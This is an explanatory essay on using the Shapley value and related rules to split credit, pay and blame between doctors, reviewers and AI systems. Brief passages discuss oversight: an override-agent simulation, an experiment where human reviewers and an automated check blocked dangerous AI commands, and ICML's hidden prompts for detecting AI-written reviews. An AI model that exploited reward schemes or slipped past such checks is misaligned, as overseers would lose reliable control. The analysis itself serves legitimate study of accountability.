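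Another of their studies resembles the earlier problem of counting one AI as several players. When the description presented the AI that decided to hack as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out the model's instructions, the human's rating dropped from 51 to 25. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so participants didn't have to lower the human's.

People also consider how hard someone tried. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, used 55 scenarios in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant uses some fraction of their strength, and the pair succeeds if their combined force is enough. The researchers compared people's ratings from earlier studies with ratings from three OpenAI models from 2024.

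People's ratings of credit and blame closely followed a formula that combines how hard each contestant tried with how easily either could have changed the result by trying more or less. The correlation was 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The language models' ratings depended mainly on the force each contestant exerted. If a weak contestant at full effort and a strong one at half effort exerted the same force, people gave the weak one more credit, while the models gave both about the same. Newer models may answer differently.

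The Shapley value also ignores effort, so if both contestants are needed to lift the box, each gets half.

People also depart from the equal split when one contribution is less likely than the other. Illari and colleagues describe experiments in which someone wins a prize only by both rolling a six and tossing heads. People rate the six as more of a cause. When either event would have been enough, they favour the more probable one. By the logic of the first case, if AI systems often found the good plan but doctors rarely recognised it, people would probably give a doctor who recognised it more than half of the credit.

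### Credit for shaping the goal

These experiments used short, invented stories. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 638 real conversations in which people worked with AI systems on programming, data analysis, writing or planning. Their program, CoTrace, breaks each goal into small requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel itinerary. A language model then identifies who introduced each requirement and whose earlier messages influenced it.

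The AI systems accounted for 11–26% of goal shaping and 96–99% of carrying the goals out. They rarely set the overall direction but contributed more to the details. When an AI offers options and the person picks one, CoTrace credits the person with creating the requirement and counts the AI as an indirect influence. Much of an AI proposer's work would therefore count as influence on the person's decisions.

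These percentages measure involvement in defining the task and are weak evidence of value. In simulations where language models played both the user and the assistant, the number of requirements was almost uncorrelated with the quality of the result. The percentages also depended on the system's design. Assistants that had to send a message before using a tool introduced 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% for those that could act silently.

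Kim and colleagues also showed ten people the analysis of their own conversations about planning a trip. They then rated their own part in carrying out the work 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale, although the scores they saw may have influenced them. In a separate test, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used CoTrace to review how students had worked with AI on an assignment. One gave a student a mark of 0, and the other left the same student's mark at 100. They had identified broadly similar patterns of AI use, so they disagreed mostly about how those patterns should affect the mark.

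### What the judgements can show

These studies are good evidence that the Shapley value doesn't describe how people assign credit. People consider who is human, how hard each party tried and how unusual each contribution was, and the worths include none of this. That doesn't make the rule wrong, because participants were often answering a different question, about authorship or blame. Even if everyone agreed that the doctor deserved 5 of the 10 points, we couldn't check this against an independent measurement, as we can with the force of gravity on a particle.

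People's judgements still matter for the conditions behind the rule. The case for symmetry rests largely on the idea that equal contributions deserve equal credit. If people reject that idea for a person and a machine even after careful thought, the argument for the equal split is weaker. The argument for Weitze's range doesn't rely on symmetry between the players, so it would be unaffected.

None of these experiments tests this directly. One could give people the four worths from the main example and ask them to divide the 10 points, telling some that the players are a doctor and an AI and others that they are two doctors. If the average split differed between the groups but stayed within the range, people would disagree with the Shapley value only about how to divide the joint effect. If many gave the AI fewer than 4 points, they would be denying it some of the credit even for what it could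 have achieved alone.

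## Can the shares be used to reward, blame or guide the two parties?

A hospital that has calculated shares for a doctor and an AI could use them to describe what happened, decide whether to keep the doctor in the process, set the doctor's pay, or assign blame after an accident. In *Shapley Values II*, Sempere (2020) makes similar distinctions and warns that the Shapley value is an imperfect tool for social purposes such as reward and punishment.

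The Shapley value works best as a description, because the shares add up to the total. In an example from *Shapley values*, saving a life takes four parties, all of them necessary, and each spends $5,000. Each can truthfully report that its $5,000 made the difference. Saving another life would cost $20,000, but someone reading one of these reports might conclude that it would cost $5,000. If each party instead claims a quarter of a life, the reader can work out the correct cost.

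### Deciding what to do next

*Shapley values* also recommends using the rule to guide choices. Suppose the two donors from the earlier example, whose joint project is worth 15 units, could instead each spend their $1,000 on a separate project worth 10. The separate projects are better because together they are worth 20. But each donor's counterfactual impact is 15 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who compare counterfactual impacts may both choose the joint project. The Shapley values are 7.5 and 10, so donors who compare those choose the separate projects. The same happens if twenty people can either share a project worth 100, to which each is indispensable, or each run their own project worth 10. Each person's counterfactual impact is 100 for the shared project and 10 for a separate one, while the Shapley values are 5 and 10. Only the Shapley value favours the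 separate projects, which are worth 200 in total.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that this works only while everybody is still deciding. If the other donor has already paid for the joint project, the remaining $1,000 would add 15 units there but only 10 elsewhere, yet comparing the shares, 7.5 and 10, still favours the separate project. Ord suggested treating decisions that others have already made as part of the circumstances. Sempere replied that this would let people manipulate each other by committing early, and that the disagreement is about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. He left it to each user to decide whose choices count as open.

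A hospital that has already installed an AI is usually in the position Ord describes. In the main example, the doctor's Shapley share is 4 points and their leave-one-out contribution is 6. Suppose the doctor could gain 5 points by treating other patients instead. A hospital that compares 5 with the share of 4 will move the doctor, and its total will fall from 10 points to 9, with 4 from the unreviewed AI and 5 from the other patients. A hospital that compares 5 with the leave-one-out contribution of 6 will correctly keep the doctor working with the AI.

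Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, defended the Shapley value against this kind of reasoning. He thought that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, discouraged cooperation by counting only counterfactual impact. In his example, three teams each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%, but each team adds only 12.5 percentage points to that chance when the other two are already at work, and these contributions sum to only 37.5 points. A funder who judges each team by its 12.5 points might reject all three. The Shapley value divides the 87.5 points equally, giving each team about 29.

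One commenter replied that 12.5 is the correct figure for a team that knows the others will go ahead. If the others might not, the team should estimate the probability that they will. The commenter's numerical example also works for reviewers. Suppose each reviewer would independently catch half of an AI's harmful proposals, catching all of them would be worth 8 points, and each reviewer costs 2 points. The hospital's net gain is 2 points with one reviewer, 2 with two, and 1 with three. With three, each reviewer's Shapley share after costs is still positive, at a third of a point, so a hospital that hires everybody with a positive share will hire one too many.

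Another commenter pointed out that the shares always sum to the team's total, so anyone who wants to maximise that sum can work with the total directly. Someone who maximises their own share may do redundant work for the credit. Manheim conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund and revised the post. He maintained, though, that separate organisations still need a way to cooperate, which better modelling of the consequences doesn't provide. A hospital and an AI company that plan separately face this problem, but it hardly arises for a hospital that controls both the software and the staffing, because that hospital can compare the expected results of each arrangement.

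### Replaceable and irreplaceable reviewers

Derek Parfit examined errors of this kind in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", and Sempere tests the Shapley value on Parfit's cases. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people must stand on a platform to lift them out. In one version, a rescuer could leave to save ten other people while a fifth person takes their place. An equal share of the miners is 25 lives, which is more than ten, so staying seems better, but leaving saves 110 people instead of 100. In another version, there is no fifth person and the rescuer could save fifty people elsewhere. Fifty is more than the equal share of 25, but if the rescuer leaves, all hundred miners die.

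Sempere finds that the Shapley value gives the right answer in both versions, whereas a commenter on Manheim's post thought it would get both wrong. They seem to mean different calculations. Sempere includes the rescuer's alternative when calculating each group's worth. With his inputs, the rescuer's share in the first version is 28 lives for leaving and 26 for staying, and in the second it is 50 for leaving and 62.5 for staying. Only the full group's worth differs between the two choices, and the formula divides that difference equally, so the ten extra lives in the first version raise each of the five shares by 2. The choice with the larger total therefore gives the larger share, and comparing shares adds nothing to comparing totals. The Shapley value gives the wrong answer when someone compares a share of one project with the whole value of another, as the hospital did with the doctor.

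If a colleague would catch the same errors, the reviewer is like the rescuer with a substitute, and the hospital should move the reviewer to any other useful work. If nobody else could catch those errors, the hospital should keep the reviewer reviewing unless the other work is worth more than preventing all the harm the errors would cause.

Parfit also imagined five people on the platform when four are enough to save the miners. Any one of them could safely leave, but the miners would die if two or more left. Spare reviewers at a hospital can be in the same position, so the hospital should recalculate their leave-one-out contributions after each departure.

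Judging reviewers one at a time can also mislead a hospital that has none yet. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) criticises "myopic marginalism", which means predicting the value of the next dollar or worker from that of the last. In its example, a farmer wants to clear lumps of hardened magma from a field, and each lump takes two people to lift. The first worker adds nothing. A farmer who concludes that the next would also add nothing never hires anyone.

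Suppose a doctor can catch an AI's errors only if a pharmacist checks the patient's other medicines, and that together they save 10 points. A trial of either one alone would find no benefit. The Shapley value gives each of them 5 points, which at least shows that both can be useful. But if the doctor's time costs 6 points and the pharmacist's costs 3, the doctor's share is less than the cost of hiring them, even though hiring both would leave the hospital 1 point better off. The hospital needs to compare what whole teams are worth with what they cost.

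Côté and Steuwer consider the Shapley value right in principle for such cases but point out that it requires knowing what untried teams would produce. They mainly discuss charities that try to end oppressive social norms. Little may change until enough people abandon the norm, and nobody knows in advance how many that is. A hospital has an easier task because it can try several teams, but it may not know how much time a reviewer needs per case to catch anything. A pilot that allows too little time would make review look useless.

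### Paying the reviewer and the vendor

A reviewer who stops a disaster that would have cost D points has a Shapley share of D/2 under automatic execution. Suppose the hospital pays reviewers this share. If a fraction q of the AI's proposals are disasters and the reviewer catches a fraction d of them, then

reviewer's pay per proposal = q × d × D / 2

hospital's remaining loss per proposal = q × (1 − d) × D

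For example, suppose D is 1,000 points, one proposal in 100 is a disaster, and the reviewer catches 90% of the disasters. The reviewer earns 4.5 points per proposal, and the hospital still loses 1 point per proposal to disasters the reviewer misses. If disasters become twice as frequent or twice as damaging, the reviewer's reward doubles to 9 points and the hospital's loss doubles to 2. A reviewer who notices that the AI keeps making the same mistake therefore has a reason not to tell the developer, because fixing it would end the rewards.

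A vendor paid by the AI's share would have a similar incentive, because it would profit if doctors lost the skill to work without its product. The AI's share rises by half a point for each point that the doctor's unaided performance, v(H), falls.

Paying leave-one-out contributions would double both incentives, since the reviewer would get D for each averted disaster and the vendor would gain a full point for each point of lost skill. It would also invite collusion. Sempere describes a case in which X kills someone, Y resurrects them, and the victim values their life at 100. X's counterfactual impact is 0 and Y's is 100. Ozzie Gooen commented that X and Y could do this a hundred times and ask for the value each time. Their Shapley values are −50 and +50, so a vendor and a reviewer who staged near misses would gain nothing in total, but only if the hospital charges the vendor for its negative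 share.

The hospital also has to pay the whole Shapley share, including its negative parts. If it paid only for averted disasters, a reviewer could earn the maximum by rejecting every proposal. Under the full formula, a reviewer who rejects a good proposal worth 10 points loses 5 points.

Even the full share can direct effort towards the wrong skill, because half of it depends on how well the doctor works alone. Suppose a week of training could raise either the doctor's unaided result by 3 points or the result with the AI by 2. A hospital that always uses the AI will want the second kind of training, but the doctor's Shapley share would rise by 1.5 points with the first and only 1 with the second. The leave-one-out contribution would not change with the first and would rise by 2 points with the second, so basing pay on it would reward the right choice here. The same reasoning applies to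 training an AI agent, where the reward takes the place of pay.

A hospital can remove much of the conflict by fixing the baseline in advance. It could have independent testers estimate v(A) once a year and pay reviewers for results above that estimate. Reporting a fault to the developer would then raise a reviewer's pay, since it improves results without changing the baseline. Until the next test, though, reviewers would also earn more whenever the developer improved the AI without their help.

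Linking pay to credit can also damage the records the hospital uses to calculate credit. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) discusses a study of Chinese newsrooms where journalists used AI widely but were reluctant to tell colleagues, because using it might look like laziness or weak editorial standards. If doctors lost pay whenever they accepted an AI's plan, they would have a similar reason to consult an AI privately and present its plan as their own. The hospital's estimate of what doctors achieve alone would then include work done by an AI.

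### Blame as lost performance

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use a different baseline for blame. They ask how much better the team would have done if an agent had acted as well as possible, instead of how it would have done without that agent. The amount to divide is the shortfall, which is the best result the team could have expected minus the result its actual behaviour led it to expect. Part of the shortfall is what one agent could have recovered by changing its own behaviour while everybody else carried on as before. Call this the agent's own improvable loss. It is the counterpart of the leave-one-out contribution, because it changes one agent and holds the others fixed. For a person and an AI, the Shapley value of this game is

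person's blame = ½ × (person's own improvable loss) + ½ × (shortfall − AI's own improvable loss)

Blame should encourage people to do better, so the paper introduces a condition called performance monotonicity. If an agent switches to behaviour that gives the team an equal or better result, and the other agents don't change, that agent's blame must not rise. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy this condition together with efficiency, symmetry and invariance. (Invariance is their version of the null player condition, under which an agent whose improvement would never help gets no blame.)

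The proof uses a single decision. In medical terms, suppose a person and an AI can each do nothing, apply a weak remedy or apply a good one. If both do nothing, the result is 0. If either applies the weak remedy, the result is 0.9 whatever the other does, because the weak remedy prevents the good one from working. If at least one applies the good remedy and neither applies the weak one, the result is 2.

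At first, both do nothing. The shortfall is 2, and either could have recovered all of it by applying the good remedy. They are in the same position, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets a blame of 1. Now suppose the person applies the weak remedy instead. The result improves to 0.9 and the shortfall drops to 1.1. But the AI can no longer improve anything, so by invariance its blame falls to 0, and by efficiency the person gets the whole 1.1. The person's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 because they improved the result, which violates performance monotonicity.

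No rule can therefore satisfy all four conditions. The Shapley value violates performance monotonicity. Blaming each agent for its own improvable loss satisfies it, as in the example, where the person's blame falls from 2 to 1.1, but the blame no longer sums to the actual shortfall. When both do nothing, this rule assigns each a blame of 2, and the total is twice the shortfall.

### When one agent can override another

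Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested the rules in a simulation that resembles human review. Two agents control one figure on a grid of 64 squares. The first agent chooses where the figure moves, and the second can override that choice for a penalty of 0.05 each time. The penalty is 0.01 for ordinary squares, 0.02 for some others and 0.5 for dangerous ones, and reaching the goal earns 1. The first agent sometimes plans its route as if the squares with larger penalties were ordinary. The second agent uses a model of the first to decide when to override, and the researchers varied that model's accuracy.

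The overriding agent acts best when its model is accurate, so a rule that encourages good work should blame it least then. Blame based on the agent's own improvable loss was lowest when the model was accurate, but blame based on the Shapley value was not. A reviewer judged by the Shapley value could therefore reduce their blame by acting on a false belief about how reliable the AI is.

The reason may lie in the last term of the Shapley formula, the shortfall minus the AI's own improvable loss. This term measures how much would still be lost to the reviewer's behaviour if the AI acted as well as possible. Frequent overrides may be right with an unreliable AI but wasteful with an excellent one. Half of the reviewer's blame therefore depends on how well they would work with an ideal AI instead of the one they have.

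As a compromise, the paper proposes a rule called average participation. It considers every possible group of agents and calculates how much the group could have recovered by improving together. It then divides that amount equally among the group's pivotal members, those whose improvement would help at least one group, and averages over the groups. A person and an AI form three groups: the person, the AI and the pair. If both are pivotal,

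agent's blame = (own improvable loss + half the shortfall) / 3

In the simulation, the overriding agent got the least blame under this rule when its model was accurate. In the example with the remedies, each party's blame is (2 + 1)/3 = 1 when both do nothing. After the person applies the weak remedy, the AI is no longer pivotal, and the person's blame falls, as it should, to (1.1 + 1.1)/3 ≈ 0.73.

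However, the rule guarantees this only while the same agents remain pivotal. If the weak remedy were worth 0.3 instead of 0.9, the person's blame would rise from 1 to (1.7 + 1.7)/3 ≈ 1.13, even though they had still improved the result.

Average participation also leaves much of the shortfall unassigned when agents need to change together. If a person and an AI could recover 1 point only by both changing their behaviour, each is blamed for 1/6 of it, and nobody is blamed for the other two thirds. Under the rule based on each agent's own improvable loss, nobody would be blamed. In a second simulation with four agents, this happened as soon as two of them had to change together, while the Shapley value always assigned the whole shortfall.

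An inquiry also has to estimate the agents' behaviour from limited records. When Triantafyllou and colleagues put their best estimate of each agent's behaviour into the Shapley formula, the result typically overstated an agent's blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. They suggest giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. This never overstates anyone's blame, but it assigns less in total as the evidence gets weaker, and they warn that too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. They conclude that no single method is best for every purpose.

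### Foresight, ability and duty

All of these rules measure the loss an agent's behaviour caused, but whether someone deserves blame also depends on what they could have known. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern separated the two questions in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), using structural models, which represent causes and effects as a system of equations. In their account, a person's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action. After an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Blame is a person's expected responsibility, given what they believed before acting.

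Suppose a reviewer approves a plan that turns out to be fatal. The reviewer's responsibility is 1, because rejecting the plan would have saved the patient. If they had good reason to think the plan had only a 1% chance of being fatal, their blame is 0.01. If a warning on the screen had raised that chance to 60%, their blame would be 0.6. The clinician in the sepsis simulation carried less than the full blame for a related reason.

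We can judge people by what they could foresee and still use the Shapley value. Meir Friedenberg and Halpern, in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), first measure each group's blameworthiness relative to a set of beliefs about how the outcome might come about. They then use the Shapley value to divide it among the group's members. Sempere similarly suggests basing reward and punishment on expected shares, given the information the person had.

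Ability also matters. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If the first car brakes, it has an 80% chance of stopping in time, and the second has a 40% chance. Neither brakes and they crash. The worth of a coalition is the probability of a crash when its members act as they did and everybody else does their best to prevent it:

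- both cars act as they did: 1
- only the first acts as it did, and the second brakes: 0.6
- only the second acts as it did, and the first brakes: 0.2
- both brake: 0.12

The Shapley value gives the first car a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24. The first car gets more because it was better able to avoid the crash. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because the crash might have happened even if both had braked.

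The same method can be applied to Anthropic's coding experiment, in which testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands and an automated check blocked 89%. In a hypothetical case, the vendor leaves the check off, the reviewer approves a dangerous command without looking, and the command does damage. The probability of damage is 1 with neither safeguard, 0.864 with only the reviewer's attention, 0.110 with only the check and 0.104 with both. The vendor's responsibility is then about 0.82 and the reviewer's 0.07. The calculation is only illustrative, but this approach could protect reviewers from taking most of the blame for damage they were unlikely to prevent.

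Measuring ability in this way rewards ignorance, because a reviewer who never learns how the AI works will catch fewer errors and therefore bear less responsibility when one gets through. To avoid this, an inquiry would have to use the ability that a properly trained reviewer should have. That standard is a judgement about duty and can't be derived from the probabilities. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

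Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate the role of duty with another collision. One driver ignores a stop sign, but no other action by that driver would have prevented the accident. The other driver obeys the law but would probably have avoided the accident by speeding. Measured by lost performance, the law-abiding driver deserves more blame, although most people would blame the one who ignored the sign. A hospital similarly needs to know whether the reviewer followed the required checks, even if following them would not have changed the result.

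Blame for wrongdoing also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. In another of the cases Sempere takes from Parfit, two people shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. The Shapley value makes each responsible for half a death. Sempere isn't sure this is wrong, since giving each person half the credit would seem acceptable if two people had simultaneously revived someone. But if these shares measured guilt, a killer could halve their blame by bringing an accomplice. Compensation payments, however, do have to add up to the damage. If two reviewers sign a dangerous plan without reading it, the hospital can divide the cost between them and still criticise each fully.

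### Who has to answer for the decision

Ye argues in a position paper that even a complete record of who contributed what doesn't settle who should be accountable. One of the paper's two cases is scientific peer review. A reviewer might take an objection from an AI, check it against the manuscript, agree with it and be able to defend it, while another might submit the same objection without understanding it. The record of where the words came from could be identical for both, but only the first reviewer has taken responsibility for the judgement.

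The organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts in 2026 to detect reviewers who broke a ban on AI use, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye thinks detecting AI use reveals little about which judgements a reviewer delegated or whether the reviewer could defend them.

Ye proposes that institutions identify the decisions for which a particular person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and make sure any errors are corrected. The proposal is untested, but it addresses a problem that dividing blame doesn't solve. If an inquiry assigns 60% of the blame to an AI, someone still has to explain the error to the patient's family, pay compensation and make sure the system is repaired. Whatever the shares, a hospital that uses menus could require the doctor to explain why they chose one plan over the others, and the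 vendor to name an employee who answers for how the AI ranks the plans.
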